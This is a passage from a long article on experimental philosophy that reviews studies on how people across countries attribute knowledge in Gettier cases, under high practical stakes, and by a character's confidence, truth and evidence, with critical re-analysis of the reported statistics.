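| Japan | 78% | 33% | 89% | 47% |

On the contrast question, the four countries are within about 10 points of each other for each story. The two stories are between 32 and 42 points apart within each country. This is hard to reconcile with separate cultural theories, but it is also awkward for a universal theory. Both beliefs are justified and true only by luck, so if nothing else mattered, the answers should have been about the same. (The experiment is probably not independent of the four-country study. The researchers recruited 520 people for one and 521 for the other, from nearly the same places, so many participants may be the same people.)

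Everyone read about the clock last, so the order of the stories could have caused some of the difference. The researchers ran a second experiment with 298 people in the United States and varied the order. Answers still differed between the stories. On the plain question, 76% denied that Paul knew but only 35% denied that Wanda did. On the contrast question, 85% denied it for Paul and 63% for Wanda. The order had a smaller effect. When participants read a Gettier case first, 79% denied knowledge on the contrast question, compared with 69% when they read it after the story about Emma.

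A third experiment replaced Emma with Albert and his red table. The difference between the hospital and the clock appeared again, but was only about 11 points on the contrast question. Reading about Albert first had no effect.

The researchers suggest that order matters because people compare a belief with a prototype of knowledge, which has features such as truth and justification. Reading about Emma's false belief draws attention to truth and gives it more weight, so Wanda's true belief then seems closer to the prototype. Albert's belief has all the usual features, so reading about him changes nothing.

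The theory model rules this out. The researchers who proposed a universal core also proposed weights that change with context. The two ideas are compatible, since people everywhere could share a prototype and respond to context in the same way.

However, the order effect needs better evidence. Both comparisons in the second experiment only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041 and 0.046). Critics of earlier experiments have also argued that people may learn something from the first story, which would make it reasonable to change their answer. The researchers reply that it is unclear what anyone could learn from Emma's story that would make Wanda's belief a better candidate for knowledge.

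The difference between the stories is better supported, and the researchers offer several explanations for it. One is that Paul relies on what someone tells him, which is a familiar way to get false beliefs. Another is that his false belief about which hospital his wife is in is obvious, whereas Wanda's false belief that the clock works is easier to overlook. A defender of the theory model could add "rests on an obvious false belief" to the list of features and give it a fixed weight. This is reasonable provided that the same weight also predicts the answers to untested stories.

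### Matched stories in 19 regions

To isolate the effect of luck, researchers need versions of one story that differ in little else. Turri and two colleagues wrote such a set in 2015. An ecologist called Darrel identifies an animal as a rare squirrel. In the ordinary version, he is right and nothing suggests that he could be wrong. In the Gettier version, he is right, but the squirrel is the only one of its kind among many animals of an almost identical species. In the false-belief version, he is looking at one of the lookalikes. Turri and colleagues found no significant difference in judgements of knowledge between the ordinary and Gettier versions, and concluded that a danger of error makes no difference to knowledge if the person is right anyway.

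In *Registered Replication Report*, Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) repeated this experiment with student research teams in 19 countries and regions. They added a story in which Gerald picks out a real building among convincing fakes, and one in which Emma picks out a real diamond among fakes. Each participant read all three stories, each in a different version, with the pairings chosen at random. Most participants answered on a scale from 0 ("believes") to 100 ("knows"). The researchers counted 40 or less as "believes" and 60 or more as "knows", and dropped the few answers in between.

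The table shows how many participants said "knows". The last two columns give the change in log-odds from the ordinary version to the Gettier version, and from the Gettier version to the false-belief version.

| Story | Ordinary knowledge | Gettier case | False belief | Effect of luck | Effect of falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel | 71% | 60% | 23% | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| Gerald | 63% | 50% | 20% | −0.5 | −1.4 |
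| Emma | 35% | 18% | 10% | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| All stories | 57% | 43% | 18% | | |

Hall and colleagues report that participants were "1.86 times more likely" to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases than in the Gettier cases. That figure is a ratio of odds. The corresponding percentages are 57% and 43%, a ratio of only about 1.3. The effect is real, but much smaller than most readers would take from that wording.

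The new results also agree with Turri's data better than with his conclusion. In the original experiment, the odds ratio was 2.00, but with 98 people in the two groups, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.77 to 5.21. Turri told the researchers that his sample might have been too small.

Luck counted against knowledge in all three stories, as it would under a shared criterion. Its weight was also nearly the same for Darrel and Gerald, as the theory model requires. Emma's story does not fit the model, because luck had almost twice as much effect there as in the other two stories, and falsehood had less than half as much effect as in Darrel's.

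Guessing could explain only part of this. If 18% of all answers were guesses, split evenly between "knows" and "believes", removing them would leave falsehood with about the same effect in Emma's story as in Darrel's. But luck would still have about twice as much effect in Emma's. Either the weights vary with the story, or the stories differ in some feature that the researchers' three versions don't capture.

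The person's ability is a plausible candidate for such a feature. Every version of Emma's story mentions that she can't tell a real diamond from a fake, whereas Darrel is an expert. That may be why only 35% of participants said that Emma knows even in the ordinary version. In an additional experiment by some of the student teams' collaborators, participants were more willing to attribute knowledge to experts than to novices. A defender of the theory model can therefore include ability among the features that matter. But a fixed weight for ability would lower all three of Emma's percentages without explaining a difference in the effect of luck between the two stories.

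Details of the wording may matter too. In another experiment by Turri and colleagues, 90% of participants attributed knowledge in the ordinary version of a similar story about Emma and a diamond. Another team had found only 25% with its own account of the same shopping trip. A difference this large suggests that people respond to cues that researchers haven't controlled. Gender could be one, since a related study found that participants attributed a woman's result to luck more often than a man's.

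Hall and colleagues also asked whether each character's result was due to luck or ability. In the Gettier cases, 66% of the participants who chose ability said "knows", compared with 31% of those who chose luck. In the ordinary cases, the figures were 73% and 38%. Perceiving ability rather than luck thus made a similar difference in both versions, about 1.5 in log-odds, which was far larger than the difference between the ordinary and Gettier versions.

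This is some of the study's better evidence for the theory model. But participants answered the question about luck after deciding whether the character knew, so some may have answered to justify their earlier verdict. The figures also combine all three stories, which could hide differences between them.

Answers on the 0-to-100 scale, which ran from "believes" to "knows", formed two clusters near the ends, even within a single version of a single story. The heuristics model predicts this clustering, but the evidence for the model is weaker than it first appears, because someone who thinks that knowledge is all or nothing will move the slider to one end whichever criteria she uses.

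Story order made little difference in Hall and colleagues' study. The pattern was the same among people who read about Darrel first, and order did not change the effect of the different versions. Because the study had thousands of participants, this result is a reason to doubt that the order effect in the earlier US experiment applies to Gettier cases generally. However, Hall and colleagues used no stories involving a hospital or a clock.

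### What the lack of variation between sites means

Hall and colleagues also estimated how much the answers varied between stories, participants and data-collection sites. The estimates were 0.600 for stories and less than 0.001 for both participants and sites. These results appear to count against cultural theories, but they are hard to interpret because the report does not specify what kind of quantity 0.600 is.

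It appears to be a standard deviation on the log-odds scale. Participants said "knows" in 52% of answers about Darrel, 44% of those about Gerald and 21% of those about Emma. The corresponding log-odds are 0.08, −0.23 and −1.32, and their standard deviation is 0.60. Squaring this gives a variance of 0.36. The kind of model that the researchers used has a fixed variance of about 3.29 for differences between individual answers, so the share due to the stories is:

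0.36 / (0.36 + 3.29) = 0.099, or about 10%

The researchers report that the stories explain between 8% and 10% of the variance, which matches reading 0.600 as a standard deviation. If it were a variance, the share would be about 15%. So the choice of story matters more than the site in this analysis, but it leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained. Together, the story, the version and the combination of the two explain only 20% to 24%.

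The effect of luck could also vary between sites even though the site variance is near zero. The models include a random intercept for each site, which captures how readily people there say "knows" overall. They don't include a random slope, which would let the effect of luck differ between sites. Suppose that 55% of people at one site say "knows" in both the ordinary cases and the Gettier cases, while at another site 70% say it in the ordinary cases and 40% in the Gettier cases. Luck makes no difference at the first site and a difference of 30 percentage points at the second, but the reported site variance could still be close to zero because the two sites have almost the same overall readiness to say "knows".

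The cultural theory predicts this sort of difference in the effect of luck. The reported models therefore count against the idea that people in some of these places are generally more willing to say that someone "knows", but they leave the cultural theory untested. The same limitation applies to individuals, who might differ greatly in how much they care about luck without differing in how often they say "knows" overall. Each person also gave only one answer for each version, which is too little to show whether anyone applies a consistent standard.

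The sample also makes it harder to draw conclusions about culture. Participants were 25 on average, 70% identified as White, and most came from universities. Nearly a third were in the United States. Taiwan and Singapore together supplied 141 people, or about 3%, and no sites were in South Asia, Africa or Latin America. The study also included none of the five groups in which a majority had said that Paul knew his wife was in hospital.

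The researchers also excluded almost half of the 9,440 people who completed the survey, mainly because they had not answered all three comprehension questions correctly. (The methods section gives a final sample of 4,826, while the abstract gives 4,724.) Hall and colleagues found similar results when they excluded only the answers to stories that a participant had misunderstood. But about 68% of participants in Hungary remained in the sample, compared with 25% in Türkiye and 20% in Taiwan, where the minimum age was also higher. If people in some countries found the stories stranger or the translations less clear, those who remained may be the ones who read the stories most like the researchers did.

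Hall and colleagues are cautious about the universal core. They think people may rely on one "to some extent", but point out that 43% of participants denied knowledge even in the ordinary cases. Their data are public, so other researchers can add a term that lets the effect of luck vary by site. This would directly test the cultural theory for Germany, Hungary or the United States. It could show little about the groups over which the dispute began, because the data include only 141 people from Taiwan and Singapore and nobody from South Asia.

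## Practical stakes: two ways of asking, two answers

Besides luck, how bad a mistake would be could affect whether people say that someone knows something. It makes sense to check a climbing rope more often than a shoelace, because a mistake about the rope could be fatal. But does a climber also need more evidence to *know* that her rope is secure than to know that her shoelace is tied? If ordinary people think so, practical stakes have a negative weight in the theory model, and otherwise their weight is zero.

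Philosophers disagree about how practical stakes bear on knowledge. Classical invariantists hold that knowledge requires the same evidence however much is at stake. Interest-relative invariantists hold that the requirement rises with the stakes for the person whose knowledge is in question. Contextualists hold that the stakes for the speaker affect what "know" means. According to Jackson's *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?*, all sides agreed until recently that people are less willing to say "knows" when more is at stake, and argued only about why.

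### When the story states the evidence

Experimenters have mostly tested this assumption with two kinds of question. In an evidence-fixed prompt, participants read what evidence a character has and judge whether she knows. In an evidence-seeking prompt, they judge how much evidence she must collect before she knows.

Rose, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, put an evidence-fixed prompt to 4,504 people at 19 sites in 16 countries. Bob and his wife drive past their bank on a Friday, meaning to deposit some money, and see long queues. Bob suggests coming back on Saturday. His wife warns him that many banks are closed on Saturdays, but he replies that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. The story adds that the bank will in fact be open. Each participant read one of two versions:

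- **Low stakes:** It is not especially important to deposit the money straight away.
- **High stakes:** The couple have written a large and important cheque. If the money isn't in their account before Monday, the bank will refuse the cheque and leave them in a very bad situation.

The researchers analysed the answers of the 78% who understood how much was at stake. About 83% of these said that Bob's claim to know was true. The stakes made a significant difference at only three sites, in Spain, Britain and Japan, and the difference was small at each.

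A stricter question offered a choice between "knows" and "thinks he knows, but doesn't actually know", much like the contrast question in the Gettier experiments. The share who said that Bob knows was 63% when the stakes were low and 58% when they were high. High stakes therefore have a weight of about −0.2 on the log-odds scale, less than half the weight of luck in the story about the squirrel. The difference was significant only in Germany and the United States. Neither country had shown a significant difference on the first question, though the United States came close.

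In *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism* (Francis, Beaman and Hansen, 2019), the stakes had no significant effect in any of six stories, even when they were far more serious than a cheque. Each story had four levels of stakes. In one, a medical researcher called Elaine is making a vaccine and correctly following a checklist. At the lowest level, a mistake would give one volunteer mild cold-like symptoms. At the highest, it would kill 100 volunteers after several days of excruciating pain. The 97 participants read every version of every story and rated either the statement that the character knows or the statement that she doesn't.

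At every level, participants agreed strongly that the characters knew, which may have hidden a small effect. This can't explain the results for Bob on the strict question, where about 40% denied that he knew.

Some evidence-fixed experiments have found small effects, but these are hard to reproduce. An experiment by Chandra Sripada and Jason Stanley found an effect in two of three pairs of vignettes. When Francis and colleagues repeated it, they found an effect only in the third pair. In that pair, participants also rated the character's evidence as weaker when the stakes were high, although the evidence was the same.

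### When participants say how much evidence is needed

Ángel Pinillos introduced the evidence-seeking prompt in 2012. Participants read about Peter, a student who has written a paper for an English class, and say how many times he has to proofread it before he knows that it contains no typos. Rose and colleagues report that the median answer was two when typos hardly mattered and five when they mattered a great deal.

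Francis and colleagues used this method with their own six stories and 109 new participants. They asked, for example, how many times Elaine needs to consult her checklist before she knows that she is making the vaccine correctly. This time the answers rose with the stakes in all six stories, although in the vaccine story they were no higher for 100 possible deaths than for 15. The stories were the same as before, so the change of question is the most likely reason for the different result.

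In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025) then put both kinds of question to 17 populations in 11 countries, speaking 14 languages. The populations included indigenous groups and others that earlier studies had not covered. Across cultures, the researchers found a stakes effect with the evidence-seeking prompt but no evidence of one with the evidence-fixed prompt. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect or how much it varied between populations. The team included Machery and Stich, who had worked on the story about Bob and concluded that stakes don't matter, so they probably weren't hoping for a stakes effect.

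### Does the evidence-seeking question measure knowledge?

Porter and colleagues conclude that what people believe about attributing knowledge differs from how they attribute it. People can be wrong about their own habits, as when someone sincerely says that good jokes are short but laughs hardest at long ones. On this reading, people could share one theory of knowledge in which stakes don't matter, but be mistaken about how they apply it.

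Another possibility is that the answers have little to do with knowledge. Buckwalter and Schaffer (2015), in *Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes*, point to the words "has to" in Pinillos's question. What someone has to do depends on what is at stake. Rose and colleagues add that the effect persists when "believes", "guesses" or "hopes" replaces "knows". Nobody needs to proofread a paper five times to hope that it has no typos, so participants were probably saying how much the paper should be proofread. This is also a problem for the reading that Porter and colleagues prefer. If the effect came from people's opinions about knowledge, it should have disappeared, or at least shrunk, when "knows" was replaced.

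Gerken's explanation is similar, but he attributes the answers to a heuristic. As Francis and colleagues describe it, participants replace the question about knowledge with one about how much evidence Elaine should gather before it is reasonable to act. Buckwalter and Schaffer, by contrast, hold that participants understand the question correctly and the researchers misinterpret the answers.

Francis and colleagues reply that they also asked how many times Elaine can consult her checklist and still not know. This negative question uses "can" instead of "need" and is hard to read as a question about when to act, yet the answers still rose with the stakes in five of the six stories. The reply has some force, but participants could have worked out the negative answer by first deciding how many checks would be enough. Replacing "know" with other verbs in the negative question would test this.

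The negative question also unexpectedly made participants more likely to answer that Elaine would never know, however often she checked. This response made up 22% of answers to the negative question and only 2% of answers to the positive one. Both questions should reveal the same standard, because if Elaine needs three checks to know, two is the most she can make without knowing. When participants did give a number, their answers to the two questions were indeed similar.

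The heuristics model allows rewording to have such an effect, but the two questions may differ in meaning. Someone who checks carelessly can check forever without knowing, which makes "never" a sensible answer to the negative question. Francis and colleagues mention this possibility. They hoped that the "never" answers would count against Buckwalter and Schaffer, since the instruction for giving them contains no "need" or "has to". But these answers became more common at high stakes in only one of their three evidence-seeking experiments.

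A more direct test would use one group's answers to write another group's vignettes. Suppose the first group asks for two proofreadings at low stakes and five at high stakes. The second group could then read that Peter has proofread his paper three times, and say whether he knows it has no typos. If the first group's numbers reflect a standard for knowledge, most of the second group should say "knows" at low stakes and "doesn't know" at high stakes. If the numbers reflect what is prudent, or a mistaken opinion about knowledge, the stakes should make little difference to the second group's answers.

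### Taking back a claim to know

Experiments on retraction complicate the division between the two prompts, because their scenarios state the evidence and the effect is still large. In *The Stakes Effect*, Shurakov (2025) repeated and extended an experiment by Dinges and Zakkou. Participants imagine driving home on a Friday with a colleague, Peter. They remember visiting the bank on a Saturday three weeks ago. After they tell Peter, "I know the bank will be open tomorrow," their partner phones.

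In the neutral version, the call is about a sick child and making dinner. In the high-stakes version, an important bill is due and finding the bank closed would be a disaster. In a third version, the partner has seen a sign saying that another branch no longer opens on Saturdays. Peter then asks participants whether they stand by their claim to know. The table shows the percentage who did not.

| Phone call | Dinges and Zakkou | Shurakov's repetition | Claim that Peter knows | Participants who first chose "I know" |
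|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| High stakes | 48% | 53% | 61% | 43% |
| Evidence against | 96% | 95% | 94% | 95% |

The last two columns come from Shurakov's changes to the experiment. In one, Peter is the person who remembers visiting the bank, and participants claim that he knows it will be open. In the other, participants first chose between "I know" and "I don't know", and only those who chose "I know" continued. This screening answers the objection that participants may have been taking back a claim they never accepted.

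Shurakov regards the results as a serious challenge to classical invariantism. They also pose a difficulty for interest-relative invariantism, because participants stop saying that Peter knows even though his own stakes have not changed.

In Shurakov's repetition, the percentage who stood by their own claim fell from 93% to 47%, a change of about −2.7 in log-odds. That is more than ten times the effect of stakes on the strict question about Bob. A single fixed weight for stakes could not produce both figures, so either the weight differs between the experiments or the experiments measure different things.

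The two ways of asking may measure different things. Standing by a claim partly means vouching for it to someone who may rely on it, and a careful person might decline to do that without thinking the claim was false. Shurakov accepts that declining to stand by a claim is not quite the same as retracting it. The stories also differ, because readers learn that Bob's bank will be open and that Elaine is following her checklist correctly, but in the story about the phone call they have to decide without knowing whether the bank will open.

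Another difference is that Bob's wife raises the possibility of a closed bank in both versions of his story. In Shurakov's experiment, the possibility comes up only in the high-stakes call. Participants may therefore have been responding to the thought of error rather than to its consequences. Dinges and Zakkou tested this explanation and, according to Shurakov, found that it accounts for only part of the effect.

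### Unsettled beliefs and thoughts of error

In *Knowledge ascriptions and the psychological consequences of changing stakes*, Nagel (2008) proposes a psychological explanation in which stakes affect judgements about knowledge indirectly, by affecting whether a person has settled on a belief. She imagines two neighbours, Lo and Hi, who both remember the bank being open on a recent Saturday. Lo's errand can wait, but Hi will lose his home if he doesn't deposit his pay before Monday. People with a lot to lose generally search for more information and take longer to make up their minds. The same memory may therefore settle the question for Lo but leave Hi undecided, and someone who hasn't settled on a belief doesn't know.

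Psychologists call the wish to settle a question the need for closure, and Nagel compares it to a thermostat that sets the point at which evidence "freezes" into belief. Good evidence suggests that stakes affect this point. Jackson describes experiments in which people judge which way dots on a screen are moving. When a wrong answer loses them time in which they could be earning money, they decide more slowly and make fewer mistakes.

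This explanation fits the theory model well. Stakes can have a weight of zero and still influence the answer by changing another feature, the character's belief. The explanation predicts that people will ask for more checks at high stakes, since Elaine will take longer to make up her mind, and that stakes will have little or no effect in the story about Bob, who says in both versions that he knows. Nagel allows for some effect even when Hi and Lo are equally confident, because Hi may then seem to have decided too hastily. That could explain the difference of five percentage points.

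The evidence-seeking results are still not fully explained. Francis and colleagues report that Pinillos found a stakes effect even after telling participants that the character had formed the belief. Participants may have imagined a less confident belief at high stakes, so this doesn't refute Nagel. The results for "guesses" are harder for her to explain, because people can guess without having settled on anything.

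Nagel explains the effect of thinking about error separately, by appealing to epistemic egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view when judging someone who knows less. *Mindreading in Gettier Cases and Skeptical Pressure Cases* counts hindsight bias as an example, since people who know how things turned out find it hard to judge what they believed beforehand. Some philosophers instead attribute the effect to the availability heuristic, by which a possibility seems more likely if it comes to mind easily, but Nagel (2010) rejects this explanation in *Knowledge Ascription and the Psychological Consequences of Thinking about Errors*.

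On this account, participants who are worrying about a closed bank judge Peter as if he were worrying too. They then no longer think his memory is enough for him to know, although nothing about him has changed. Four studies in *Salience and Epistemic Egocentrism* support part of this account. Mentioning a possibility of error made participants less willing to attribute knowledge, and egocentrism explained some of the change. Giving participants more motivation did not seem to make them less egocentric.

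Gerken also treats the effect of a salient alternative as a bias, as in the case of Kim and the gin. Both accounts predict little difference between the two versions of Bob's story, because his wife mentions the same alternative in each. They predict more retractions after the high-stakes phone call, where a closed bank comes up. They could explain why the negative question about Elaine produced so many "never" answers, if asking how she could fail to know makes people think of ways she could. Mentioning an alternative while keeping the stakes low would separate the effect of the alternative from the effect of the stakes.

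Jackson thinks the evidence-fixed experiments miss a real stakes effect. He hypothesises that people adopt a standard suited to a practical task when the task feels close to them, because it is happening here and now to someone they care about. A stranger's cheque in a made-up story would be too distant. This would explain why participants who imagine their own bill going unpaid respond so strongly, even when the claim is about Peter. Jackson's hypothesis is also a version of the heuristics model, since the standard changes with the judge's situation. But the retraction experiments differ from the story about Bob in too many ways to confirm it. A better test would vary only whether the story is about a stranger or the participant's own family.

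### The same split in many populations

The cultural theory predicts that stakes will matter more in some cultures than in others. Rose and colleagues found no significant variation between sites in the effect of stakes on answers to either question, although sites differed in how readily people said that Bob knew. The test could have missed moderate differences. A typical site had about 150 participants, so the margin of error for the effect of stakes at one site is roughly 15 percentage points either way.

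The split that Porter and colleagues found makes separate cultural theories less likely. If each culture had its own view of stakes, we would expect some populations to be stricter at high stakes on both questions, and others to ignore stakes on both. An overall split could hide a few such populations. Cultures could also agree about stakes but disagree about luck, or about whether a community has to accept a way of forming beliefs.

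The split helps much less in choosing between a universal theory and shared heuristics. If there is a universal theory, people everywhere may give stakes no weight when they judge knowledge, and understand the evidence-seeking question as one about sensible precautions. If there are shared heuristics, people everywhere may use one rule when a story gives them the evidence and another when they have to say how much is needed. In either case, answers should depend a great deal on which question is asked and very little on the country, so testing more countries would not show which explanation is right.

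Researchers could learn more by asking the same people, side by side, how many times Peter must proofread his paper before it is reasonable to hand it in and how many times before he knows that it has no typos. If people share a theory in which stakes do not affect knowledge, and had only mistaken the second question for the first, seeing both should make the difference clear. Their number for handing in the paper should still rise with the stakes, but their number for knowing should not. If both numbers keep rising, misunderstanding becomes a much less plausible explanation.

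## Conviction, truth and evidence: what moves the word "knows" in a US experiment

Experiments on luck and stakes mostly change one feature of a story at a time, so they can't show how much each feature counts compared with the others. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues (2026) varied belief, truth and evidence independently in one set of stories. Their paper fully reports Helen Fischer's finding that conviction affects use of the word "knows" more than truth does. They posted it as a preprint in March 2026, without peer review, and some of its figures don't agree with each other.

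### Sixteen stories about Steve

The participants were 1,295 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender and political affiliation. Each read 16 short vignettes about a man called Steve and judged whether he knows a scientific claim. The two claims were that an astrophysical phenomenon called Galactic Pulse exists and that nitrous oxide emissions accelerate climate change. The researchers chose astrophysics as a politically neutral topic and climate change as a contested one.

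Every vignette stated whether the claim was true, whether Steve was confident or uncertain about it, and whether he was open to new ideas or tended to stick to his beliefs. It also gave him one of six grounds for the claim. He had read several high-quality studies or a few preliminary ones, or he had heard about the matter from most or only a few of his friends in his own party, or from most or only a few of his acquaintances in an opposing party. This made 48 versions (6 × 2 × 2 × 2) for each of the two claims, and each participant saw a random 16 of the 96.

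Researchers call this a conjoint design. The features vary independently, so stories with a confident Steve and stories with an uncertain Steve contain the same mixture of true and false claims and of good and bad evidence. The difference in how often people say "knows" must therefore come from Steve's confidence. This difference is the average marginal component effect of confidence, meaning the average change in the probability of an answer when one feature changes and the others keep the same mixture. Because it is an average, an effect of 20 percentage points could mean 20 points in every story, or 40 points in half of them and nothing in the rest.

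### What moved the answers

The probability of "knows" was 42 percentage points lower when Steve was uncertain than when he was confident, and 18 points higher when the claim was true than when it was false. Steve's open-mindedness made no detectable difference.

Evidence had a small effect. In astrophysics, "knows" was 7 to 9 points less likely with any of the five other grounds than with several high-quality studies, and three of these differences were statistically significant. For climate change, the differences were 4 to 6 points, and none was significant. The abstract gives a range of 0 to 5 points, lower than most of these figures. The discussion describes the effect of belief as four to five times that of evidence, but based on the averages printed beside that claim, it is about seven to ten times.

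The study also measured the effect of evidence much less precisely than the effect of belief. Fischer and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of 4 points. But comparing two of the six grounds within one topic uses only a fraction of the answers, so the margin of error is about 7 points either way, and the comparison can reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or larger. The results for climate change therefore don't establish that evidence made no difference there.

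The table shows the predicted percentage of "knows" answers for some combinations of features.

| Steve's belief | The claim | Steve's grounds | "Knows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | True | A few preliminary studies (astrophysics) | 74% |
| Confident | True | Only a few friends or acquaintances (astrophysics) | 72% |
| Confident | False | Any of the six | About 47–50% |
| Uncertain | True | Several high-quality studies | 31% |
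| Uncertain | True | Friends or acquaintances | About 21–25% |

Fischer and colleagues write that "more than half" of participants attributed knowledge to Steve when he was confident of something false, but their predicted values are at or just under half. These values are shares of answers rather than of people, and each participant judged about four such stories, so the share of people who said "knows" at least once could be much higher. The paper's other headline figure is that about a quarter said "knows" when an uncertain Steve had strong evidence for a true claim. With strong scientific evidence, the predicted value is nearer a third.

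In the table, truth also seems to have mattered more when Steve was confident, adding about 25 points. Since the average effect of truth was 18 points, it must have added only about 11 when he was uncertain. The interaction between truth and belief was also significant on the log-odds scale, so the difference isn't just a result of comparing percentages.

We would expect this interaction from people who think that knowing something requires believing it. If Steve doesn't believe the claim, he can't know it, even if it's true. But the high percentages for false claims and for weak evidence conflict with justified true belief.

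### One theory or one dominant cue?

The effects of belief and truth were almost the same in both topics. Uncertainty lowered "knows" by 40 points in astrophysics and 43 in climate change, and truth raised it by 18 points in each. The effects were also fairly stable across political groups. Uncertainty lowered "knows" by 35 to 45 points, and falsehood lowered it by 14 to 20. On the log-odds scale used for the theory model, the percentages in the table imply weights of roughly 2 for confidence and 1 for truth.

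This looks like a single theory, though few philosophers would accept it. But this is a weak test of either model, because each topic contains only one claim and the sentences about Steve are nearly identical. The interaction between truth and belief may be less stable. It was 1.89 in astrophysics and 1.21 in climate change, a borderline significant difference if the two estimates are independent.

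Confidence outweighs all the other cues. This fits the heuristics model, since people may be using a shortcut such as "go by how sure he is", but a large fixed weight for confidence would produce the same result. The shortcut also can't be the only rule in use, because truth still makes a difference when Steve is confident.

Two rules could fit the answers better than one. Suppose that about half the participants say Steve "knows" whenever he is confident, a quarter say so only if his claim is also true, and the rest say he doesn't know in either case. Then about 50% would say "knows" when his belief is confident but false, and 75% when it is confident and true. But the same percentages could come from people who all weigh confidence and truth in the same way and are often unsure of the answer.

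The individual answers, which Fischer and colleagues have made public, could help separate these possibilities. If some people say "knows" in all four or so of their stories about a confident, mistaken Steve and others never do, each person may have a consistent standard, but Americans don't share one. If most people give mixed answers, researchers can look for features of the stories that predict when their answers change. Analysing only the first vignette each person read would also be useful, because someone judging 16 similar stories may start using a shortcut that she wouldn't use for a single case.

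Political attitude is a better test of whether the weights depend on the case. Among liberal participants, weaker or non-scientific grounds lowered "knows" by up to 17 points in the climate stories, and acquaintances in the opposing party had an especially clear effect. Among moderates, the effect of evidence was weaker and less consistent. There was no such pattern in astrophysics, and political attitude didn't systematically change the effects of belief or truth in either topic.

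A contested topic may thus trigger a rule about whose word to trust. However, liberals may apply the same standard to both topics but think that their opponents are worse informed about the climate than about astrophysics, so that the quality of Steve's evidence differs between topics. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask participants how reliable they consider each source on each topic. They should also test directly whether the political groups differ, since an effect that is significant in one group and not in another may be about the same size in both.

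Everyone in the sample lived in the United States, so the experiment can't show whether any shared theory is American or universal. Repeating it in other countries would be a good test of this if the analysis let the effects of belief and truth vary by country.

### When "knows" means "feels sure"

Most epistemologists find it "overwhelmingly plausible that what is false cannot be known", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. People who say that Steve knows something false may disagree, or they may be using "knows" to mean that Steve thinks he knows it.

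The second use is common in stories. In *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection* (2014), Buckwalter gave people the sentence "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers", which went on to say that two doctors proved that bacteria cause them. Asked whether this meant that everyone "thought they knew" or "really did know", 91% chose "thought they knew". Philosophers call this use protagonist projection because the speaker describes a situation in words that the character would use.

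Gonnerman, Poag and colleagues, in *In Our Shoes or the Protagonist's?*, tested whether projection explains why people attribute knowledge to characters who have bad reasons for their beliefs. In one story, a boy, Brian, dreams that Pythagoras's theorem is true and believes it as a result. His teacher later introduces it in class. 74.7% of participants agreed that Brian already knew the theorem, but only 40.4% chose that answer when the alternative was that he "thought he already knew" it.

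If the same thing happened in the experiment about Steve, a contrast question should remove many of the "knows" answers. The plain question may even have encouraged projection, because answering "no" to "Does Steve know that Galactic Pulse exists?" can suggest that it exists and Steve is unaware of it.

But two other experiments by Gonnerman and colleagues count against projection as the main explanation, at least for the stories they used. In the first, a delusional student called Ryan believes whatever demons tell him about who Canada's finance minister is. When the demons had named the right person, 72.2% of participants answering a plain question said that Ryan knows, compared with only 20.5% when the demons had named the wrong one. If participants were only reporting how things seemed to Ryan, whether the demons were right should have made little difference.

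In the second, a student learns a true fact either from a respected professor or from a demon. Offering participants the wording "only thinks he knows" reduced attributions of knowledge more for the professor's student than for the demon's. Projection predicts the opposite, because the professor's student has a much better claim to real knowledge. The new wording may have made participants stricter about everyone.

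A rerun of Steve's stories should therefore ask both questions and compare how much "knows" answers drop for true and false claims. If people were reporting Steve's view of himself, the contrast question should reduce "knows" answers much more for false claims than for true ones. If it reduces both by the same amount on the log-odds scale, people may just be applying a higher standard.

The results for Ryan are also hard to explain with a theory that gives truth the same weight in every case. The truth of the claim changed the log-odds of "knows" by about 2.3 for him and about 1.1 for a confident Steve. Ryan's figure is very uncertain because his story had only 75 participants, but the difference is large.

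Participants' own confidence is also related to whether they say someone knows. Spatan and Semenescu (2024), in *Feeling of Certainty and the Shiftiness of Knowledge Utterances*, asked 883 people whether a student who names the capital of France or Lithuania knows the answer. Agreement that she knows correlated at 0.76 with participants' own confidence in the answer. The design doesn't show that confidence caused the agreement, and people may be more generous to a student who names a familiar capital. Still, someone who has just read that Galactic Pulse does not exist should have no confidence that it does, so it is surprising that about half the answers credited Steve with knowledge, unless some participants meant only that he felt sure.

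### Does an uncertain Steve believe the claim?

The large effect of conviction challenges the traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief less than it appears to. The experiment compared a man who is confident that Galactic Pulse exists with a man who is uncertain whether it does. The second man arguably doesn't believe that it exists. If so, participants who said he doesn't know were giving the answer that the traditional account implies.

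For the same reason, we can't conclude from effects of 42 and 18 points that people care more than twice as much about conviction as about truth. The size of an effect in a conjoint experiment depends on how far apart the researchers set the two levels. If the less confident Steve had been "fairly sure", the effect of belief might have been much smaller.

People sometimes attribute knowledge to someone who is very unsure. Philosophers discuss an examinee who has learned a date but feels she is guessing when she writes the correct answer. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested this story and four similar ones. Most participants said the characters knew the fact in question, but only a minority said the characters believed it. Four further studies in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) also challenged the view that knowledge requires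 belief.

Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, reply that the examinee does believe the right answer, in the sense that the belief is stored in her mind even though she doesn't feel convinced of it. When they highlighted this sense of belief, participants' answers fitted the view that knowledge requires such belief.

The examinee case shows that people sometimes say someone "knows" an answer even when that person isn't confident of it. Under the heuristics model, this could be because an exam calls up a rule about correct answers. A defender of the theory model could say that the examinee has a stored belief and the uncertain Steve has none. Adding a third Steve, who thinks that Galactic Pulse exists but isn't certain, would help to separate belief from confidence. If participants treated him much like the confident Steve, the original effect would come mainly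 from whether Steve believes the claim at all.

### Why good evidence made so little difference

The weak effect of evidence is harder to reconcile with earlier findings. In four experiments, Starmans and Friedman (2012) found that people attributed knowledge only when a belief was both true and justified. One explanation is that Steve's grounds didn't differ enough, since he always had some reason to accept the claim, even if it was only the word of a few acquaintances.

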